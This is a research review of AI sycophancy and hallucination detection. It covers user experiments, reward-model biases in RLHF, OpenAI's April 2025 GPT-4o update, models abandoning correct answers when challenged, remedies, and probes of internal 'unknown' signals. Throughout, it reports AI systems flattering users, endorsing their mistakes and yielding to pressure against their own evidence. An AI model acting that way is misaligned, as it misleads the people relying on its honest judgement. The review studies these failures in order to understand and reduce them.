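Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 English-speaking adults in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic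 or not. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
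| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. Half of the messages from the sycophantic condition included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters from the other condition. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these differences.

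These are large effects for a single conversation, but the experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving replies making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because the community had ruled against the person, but the stakes were hypothetical. All three experiments measured intentions shortly afterwards, and none tracked whether people made peace.

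Participants rated a reply lower when told that an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, so making chatbots sound more neutral is unlikely to help. The replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

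The facts a sycophantic chatbot selects may affect users' attitudes more than its flattery does. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rathje and others that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more and think better of it, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. These results suggest that a model that stopped flattering users but still selected evidence to suit them would be less pleasant to talk to and about as misleading.

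People also preferred the model that misled them. Those who used the sycophantic version trusted it 6 to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back. Of the experts surveyed, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. Developers who train models on users' ratings are therefore likely to reward sycophancy.

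## Why do models give way to users who are wrong?

There are two main explanations for why a model drops a correct answer or endorses a user's mistake. One is that post-training rewards agreement, because the people whose preferences guide it like replies that agree with them. The other is that the model was unsure of its answer, so slight pressure was enough to change it. If training is responsible, a model should give way to a user's wishes even when those wishes carry no information about the facts. Uncertainty should instead make it give way mainly on questions where it already had little confidence, and as much to a stranger's opinion as to the user's.

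### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the training explanation in detail. They first showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%. All three companies had trained their models on human feedback, so the feedback was an obvious possible cause.

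The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful of the two. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which response the crowdworkers preferred. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful responses.

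Raters don't generally prefer flattery to truth, but they go wrong more often when the truth is hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the replies probably persuaded rather than flattered them. Each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, however, so the test shows how raters respond to a very persuasive model, not how often they make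 this mistake in ordinary work.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Meta, separates agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers graded responses in three preference datasets for how far they agreed with the user, and graded the user's claims for validity. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues used.

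| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because it rewards agreeing with people who are right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies to their own prompts. Its users' preference for agreement was much stronger on invalid moral claims than overall. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may believe the misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

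### How a small bias grows

A weak preference can have a large effect because post-training doesn't simply copy the raters' preferences. It searches for replies that score highly on them. A common form of this training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The second term penalises the trained model for moving away from the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that pull. The model that maximises the whole expression gives each reply a probability proportional to

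$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the user is wrong and that every reply that agrees earns a bonus of $b$ over every reply that corrects the mistake. Adding up the probabilities of each kind of reply gives

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\,b/\beta}$$

If the original model agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. When $b/\beta$ is 1.5, training multiplies these odds by about 4.5, to 1.12, so the model agrees about 53% of the time. If the pull towards the original model were half as strong, it would agree about 83% of the time.

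A small bonus can produce this change. In the usual type of reward model, if one reply scores $b$ higher than another, the odds that raters prefer it are $e^b$ to 1. If raters prefer agreement in 56% of comparisons, about the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any one feature, $b$ is about 0.24. With a $\beta$ of 0.16, a bonus of that size is enough to raise the frequency of the habit from 20% to 53%.

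In practice, agreeing replies get a range of scores, and so do correcting ones. The multiplier is then the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing replies divided by the same average among correcting replies. When $\beta$ is small, the highest scores dominate both averages, so a few very highly rated agreeing replies can increase agreement even if correcting replies score higher on average.

By the same arithmetic, optimising for the reward reduces sycophancy wherever the reward favours correction. To find out how often the reward favours agreement instead, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.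 They then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others.

This may explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies made answers that repeated a user's mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet, less common, but such answers became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or the fine-tuning on example responses must have contributed.

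### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a reward change followed by sycophancy in a widely used product. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable replies.

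OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive signals from users. Those signals were a poor safeguard because the new reward had partly encouraged the model to win users' approval. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

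In its first statement, which a user quoted on the company's community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The explanation fits the theory well, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the new reward. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

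### Training for warmth

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher isolated the effect of friendliness in controlled experiments published in *Nature* in 2026. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise the results, training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy and increase its sycophancy. This is probably because such training changes the content of replies, since a warm tone alone had no significant effect on users' judgement in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

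Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed one way well-meant goals can end up rewarding agreement. Developers can replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against a written rubric. The researchers had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

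For each of 20 such values, they then trained a small Llama model twice, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with one that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to emphasise the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. But the researchers had picked these values as likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Three points is also a small difference for rubrics as blunt as the one for social harmony.

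Their tests of 14 finished models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, provide stronger evidence that models respond to what the user wants to hear as well as to the facts. Without any other information about the user, the models agreed inappropriately on 34.2% of prompts in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% in which the user seemed open to it. Users who don't want to be corrected are no more likely to be right. They may sound more certain, which a model could treat as weak evidence, but that would hardly justify more than doubling the rate.

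A short profile of the user, placed directly before the question, also raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models. The increase averaged 7.0 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Do models yield because they are unsure?

To test the other explanation, researchers must measure the model's confidence before anyone contradicts it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They derived its confidence from its token probabilities. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a second, imaginary model and let it choose again. In half the conditions they hid its first answer, because models tend to stick to an answer they can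 see.

The more confident the model was at first, the less often it changed its answer. When the first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, the model nearly always switched if its confidence was below a certain level and rarely switched if it was above. The table shows the confidence at which it switched half the time. By Bayes' rule, it should switch only if its own confidence is below the adviser's accuracy.

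| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which the model switched half the time | Confidence at which it should be indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

A model that was 70% sure of its answer usually changed it when an adviser who was right only 50% of the time disagreed, though with two options such an adviser is no better than chance. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice raised it about 1.1 times as much as it prescribes. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model also overreacted to opposing advice.

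These results partly support the uncertainty explanation. Low confidence makes a model easier to sway, but it can't explain why a model that is 90% sure defers to an adviser with 60% accuracy. The results don't fit a simple tendency to please either. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this tendency should make a model overreact to agreement as much as to disagreement, and the adviser here was another model, not the user. They suggest that training on human preferences might have made models too deferential to anyone who contradicts them. Repeating the experiment on models without that training would test this.

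A model's stated confidence seems to offer less protection. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the answer's chance of being right, so a high figure may not be a sound estimate even before a user objects.

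In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 problems in mathematics and reasoning. They replied to every answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", and tested both replies on the same first answers. The table shows what share of right answers became wrong and what share of wrong answers became right.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
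|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 1% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 54% | 9% | 23% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7% | 14% | 71% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 8% | 9% | 19% | 14% |

Claude abandoned 9 right answers after "Are you sure?" and 93 after "You are wrong!" Its initial confidence can't explain the difference, because the first answers were the same. GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, abandoning more than twice as many right answers after the milder challenge as after the stronger one. Treating a flat contradiction as better evidence of a mistake than a question could explain Claude's results, but no sensible reading of the evidence would explain GPT-5.2's. The two models seem to have learned different habits for particular phrases.

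Saadat and Nemzer also had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the rating to the model's score when its answer was right and subtracted it when the answer was wrong. Gemini had the highest total, 13,795, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy that always gave a rating of 100 would have scored 13,800. The totals therefore can't show that good calibration made Gemini so stable, and the study doesn't report whether the answers that changed were the low-confidence ones.

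The two explanations also reinforce each other. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training has little effect where the original model rarely agrees with a false claim, so a reward for agreement does the most damage where the model's answers already vary. With the multiplier of 4.5 from the earlier example, a model that agrees with a false claim 1% of the time would agree about 4% of the time after training, an increase of 3 points. For a model that starts at 20%, the increase is 33 points.

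### When should a model yield?

Giving way is sometimes the right response, because a user's opinion, like an objection, can itself be evidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure that the answer is A and 20% sure that it is B, and the user says it is B. What the model should conclude depends on how often users say B when B is true and how often they say it when A is true:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{user says } B)}{P(A \mid \text{user says } B)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{user says } B \mid B)}{P(\text{user says } B \mid A)}$$

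If users say B 60% of the time when B is true and 10% of the time when A is true, a user saying B raises the odds of B from 0.25 to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. B is now 60% likely, so the model should change its answer. If the figures are 30% and 25%, the odds rise only to 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. B is then 23% likely, so the model should keep its answer. The first case may well fit a user describing their own street, and the second may well fit a user who half remembers a quiz answer.

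Suppose a model favors answer A, a user says B, and one of the two answers is right. If the model is 80% sure of A, it should yield only if the user is more than four times as likely to say B when B is true as when A is true. If it is 99% sure, it should require a ratio of more than 99. A poorly calibrated model will apply the wrong threshold even if it judges the user's reliability perfectly.

Researchers rarely know these ratios, so they can't easily tell how much of a change is justified. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, get around this by asking a model for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party ("Emma believes"), and with the same opinion from the user ("I believe"). If the model treats opinions purely as evidence, the third party's opinion and the user's should have about the same effect. They count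 any extra movement towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

They applied the method to questions without certain answers, such as how a negotiation will end or whether an action is moral. The table shows the average shift towards the stated opinion for six models, in log odds. A shift of 0.07 would move a probability of 50% to about 52%, and a shift of 1.16 would move it to about 76%.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's |
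|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect was statistically significant for every model, which counts against the view that uncertainty alone makes models yield. Its size varied widely. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's movement would have occurred whoever held the opinion, and without the third party for comparison, all of it would have looked like sycophancy. Almost all of the smallest Llama model's movement occurred only when the opinion was the user's.

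The comparison is imperfect because a user often knows more about their own situation than a stranger does, which would justify giving the user's view some extra weight. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning only one outside opinion may also imply that the user shares it, in which case the method understates sycophancy.

BASIL also measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't, and how likely the outcome is given that evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last figure from the others, and the model's error is the gap between its last answer and the figure the rule gives. A user's opinion usually increased the error of models that had already overreacted to the evidence. It reduced the error of those that had underreacted, because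 it happened to push them in the right direction. This measure gives the opinion itself no weight as evidence, so it can't distinguish a user whose view should settle the matter from one whose view should be ignored.

### Agreement inside the network

A model's agreement can look the same whether the user is right or wrong. The 2025 study by Vennemeyer and others found that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement each have their own representation inside a model. A representation is a pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

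The separation between agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones suggests that some information about the user's mistake remains in the network while the model agrees. If the model yielded only because the user had convinced it, we would expect the two kinds of agreement to look much alike. This isn't proof, since false claims may also differ from true ones in wording or familiarity. The finding fits the MASK results, in which models under pressure contradicted answers they had given consistently to neutral questions.

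### Remedies and their costs

A good remedy for giving in has to preserve right answers without blocking valid corrections. Gemini came closest in Saadat and Nemzer's test, keeping 92% of its right answers and fixing 35% of its wrong ones after being told "You are wrong!" Even so, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 all ended up with fewer right answers than if they had ignored the challenge. The simplest remedy, training models never to change their answers, would therefore have raised their scores in this test. But the researchers sent the same message whether or not the answer was right, so it carried no information about correctness. Real objections do carry some, and users often give reasons for them.

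Users can remove some of the pressure by asking "Is it B?" instead of saying "I think it's B". BASIL gives a rough estimate of how much this could help. Compared with a condition that left out everyone's opinion, stating the user's view shifted the log odds by an average of 0.55 for Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out the user's view also removes information, however. In the example where users' opinions are informative, a model without the user's view would leave B at 20% when it should be at 60%. A question isn't always neutral either, since GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?"

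Developers can leave out the user's profile when a question calls for facts or frank criticism. Leaving it out requires no retraining, and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests it would have avoided the average increase of 7.0 points. But this doesn't reduce the sycophancy that remains without a profile, and the assistant can no longer tailor its answer to the user.

Changing what training rewards addresses the cause more directly, and judging replies better could help a great deal. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. They drew 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. About 75% of the kept replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies. No such judge exists for most questions. Asking the reward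 model to favour truthful replies also helped, but much less.

There is less evidence on changing the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a more representative group of raters and a better balance of valid and invalid claims, but they did not train models on the three datasets they compared. In their rubric experiment, emphasising the opposite of agreeable values lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with a neutral rubric.

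Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the simple example, the penalty equals the bonus $b$, so the model still agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this general kind reduced sycophancy.

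Applying the penalty correctly requires knowing which users are wrong. Otherwise, a remedy for sycophancy can make a model stubborn with users who are right. Suppose a developer who can't tell true claims from false ones doubles the penalty to reduce the original habit, and applies it to all agreement. Agreement with the false claim falls from 20% to about 5%. But if the original model agreed with a certain true claim 80% of the time, and agreeing with that claim earns the same bonus, the model would now agree with it only about 47% of the time.

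Atwell and colleagues rewarded consistency, so they didn't need correct answers. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities close to those that Bayes' rule implies from its other estimates, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. They tried two methods, fine-tuning on good examples and training on pairs in which the more consistent estimate was preferred.

| | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when the opinion is the user's | Total |
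|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Fine-tuning on examples nearly eliminated the model's special treatment of the user, but strangers' opinions now swayed the model much more. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question instead of one, the total effect of the user's opinion rose after this fine-tuning, from 0.51 to 0.77. Training on pairs reduced the total effect whether they sampled one estimate or five, so it looks like the better method. Both results come from one very small model, and neither measures how well the model would accept a correction backed by good reasons.

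Steering changes the network's activations while it generates text. Researchers find the pattern of activations that accompanies sycophantic agreement and subtract it at each step. This needs no new preference data, but it requires access to the network's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't do it themselves. The main risk is again stubbornness, because if the pattern represents agreement in general, subtracting it would also suppress agreement with users who are right. Vennemeyer's results suggest that developers could weaken sycophantic agreement without weakening genuine agreement. But this may not hold when a user corrects a mistake the model is confident about, because there may be nothing in the network that marks the user's claim as true.

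## Does anything inside a model register that it does not know?

Models have internal signs of ignorance, and some of these affect whether a model answers or abstains. The best-established signs indicate whether a name or subject is familiar, which is less useful than indicating whether an answer is true. Researchers look for these signs by reading a network's activations, or by changing the activations and observing how the output changes.

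### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. The researcher asks the model several thousand questions, records the activations at one layer and one token, and labels each reply right or wrong. If $h$ is the list of recorded numbers, a linear probe estimates

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to the labels and leaves the model unchanged. The probe then has to separate right replies from wrong ones on new questions.

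Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did this with four small open models and ten datasets. Earlier work had mostly read the last token of a reply. They read the tokens that hold the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, which improved the results considerably. The table gives AUROC for two chat models on three of the datasets, next to the best score they got from token probabilities.

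| | Token probabilities | Probe at the end of the question | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, pronouns | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, pronouns | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The middle column shows that, before the model writes any of its answer, its activations hold some information about whether the answer will be right. But the gain over token probabilities varies, and is only 0.04 for Llama on trivia, the task closest to ordinary factual questions.

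### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A probe produces a score without showing what in the activations it responds to. A feature is easier to interpret. It is a direction in the space of activations that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each set of activations from a few directions out of a very large stock:

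$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active it is. Training penalises the number of active features, so each one tends to stand for something specific. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

To test whether a feature has a causal effect, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. If the output changes as the feature's label predicts, and random directions don't have the same effect, the feature plays a causal role.

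Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they searched for features active on one group but not the other across all four entity types. One such feature responds to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

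Researchers tested the "known" and "unknown" features on the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, using 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to nearly 100%, and could make the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

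The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads move information between tokens, and some of them normally carry facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, these heads attended less to the name.

The autoencoders had learned the features from the base model, although the chat model is the one that refuses. Pretraining therefore seems to teach the model to recognize names, and post-training to connect that recognition to refusal. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by a different method in *H-Neurons*. They found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its individual computing units, could predict hallucinations, and that the same neurons were already predictive in the base model.

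### A default refusal and how it fails

The most detailed account of such a mechanism is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues approximated Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more interpretable model containing 30 million features. For a single prompt, they could graph which features drove which others, then check the graph by intervening on Claude itself.

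When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. In the graph, this reply traces back to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks an assistant something. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities and known answers suppress these features, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

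This suggests that a model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to switch off its refusal but the model lacks the requested information. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and were suppressing the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the known-entity features strongly enough made Claude decline.

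The account is persuasive for these prompts but incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question. The graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. These results don't show how many of Claude's hallucinations start with a familiar name.

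### Familiarity or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied such errors on a larger scale. They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on something the model associated with the subject, as when it places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, whereas a small one suggested a guess that had little to do with the subject, such as a birthplace for an unknown Brenda Johnston.

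| | Errors driven by associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number (the model also gave 3,506 right answers) | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC against right answers, probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AUROC against right answers, token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Refusals on new cases after training to refuse this type | 33% | 82% |

The probe detects guesses about unfamiliar subjects very well. It does much worse on association-driven errors, which come from the same sort of recall as right answers, and token probability is useless for detecting these. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether what it recalls is true. Their refusal training supports this. After the model had learned to refuse the guesses, it refused 28% of the association-driven errors and 29.5% of the right answers, so on familiar subjects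 its refusals were no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones.

Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors, but their share rose with the subject's fame, from about 1% for the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia to about 29% for the most viewed. People presumably ask about famous subjects more often, so these hard-to-detect errors may be more common in actual use than in the test.

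The boundary between the two types is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers set it at the average shift for right answers, so some of the "other" errors probably depended on associations as strong as those behind many correct replies. But Orgad and colleagues found a similar contrast without this boundary. When they sampled 30 answers per question, probes identified the questions that drew many different answers (AUROC 0.84 to 0.90) much better than those on which the model kept repeating one mistake (0.59 to 0.67).

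Familiarity may not be the only signal, however. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examined 12 models, including two Qwen3 reasoning models, and distinguished two routes by which information reaches a probe. One starts from the key words of the question, as the familiarity account would predict, and the other depends on the generated answer. A probe may classify some answers as wrong regardless of what the model recalled about the subject.

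### Do probes transfer between subjects?

If a network had a single internal marker of falsehood, a probe trained on trivia should also detect mistakes in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested this on every pairing of their ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on unfamiliar data, but they rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

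Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found better transfer in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but it performed barely above chance (AUROC about 0.55) on cases in which the model had changed its answer to suit a user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type of case, so a general direction existed that the narrower training hadn't found. The researchers conclude that the network contains both general and specialised truth directions.

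The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Most of Ying's statements came from another model, and many were as simple as "A triangle has three sides". Spotting a false statement of this kind is easier for a model than spotting its own mistakes, which cluster where its knowledge is poor. Good transfer on clear statements is therefore weak evidence that a probe would catch hallucinations in a new subject.

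Work on individual neurons also finds a real signal of hallucination, but it isn't confined to a few special neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) retested Gao's claims and confirmed that small sets of neurons predict hallucinations, and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random ones. But no neuron was selected for all three of its question sets, and the chosen neurons seemed to be samples from larger correlated groups.

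Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to a model's own uncertainty. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that HaluEval, a common test, puts the correct answer and the hallucinated one in the same prompt, which lets a classifier exploit differences in wording. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations from the activations of a separate model that only read the text. The replies it tested were supposed to stick to supplied documents, so a separate model could in principle detect claims the documents didn't support. The paper did not also train a probe on the original model's activations, so it is unclear how much extra information they contain.

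### Does the model use the information?

Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would show only that the information is present, not that any later part of the network uses it.

Interventions are the best reply to this objection. Altering the name-recognition features changes whether a model refuses, so later parts of the network must use them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, extended the argument from familiarity to confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B four-option factual questions with a fifth option to abstain. They then picked 50 questions it had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly favoured its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it barely did. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering direction.

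On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Some effect on abstention could be expected, because the researchers built the steering direction from two groups chosen partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining. But an analysis of the intermediate steps attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model chose at a given level of confidence.

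But the signal was a poor guide to correctness. At the most cautious setting, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the boldest, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If those included all the questions it answered at the cautious setting, about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the cautious setting withheld answers that were nearly as accurate as the ones it gave. Probes on the activations just before the answer did no better, with an AUROC of 0.59.

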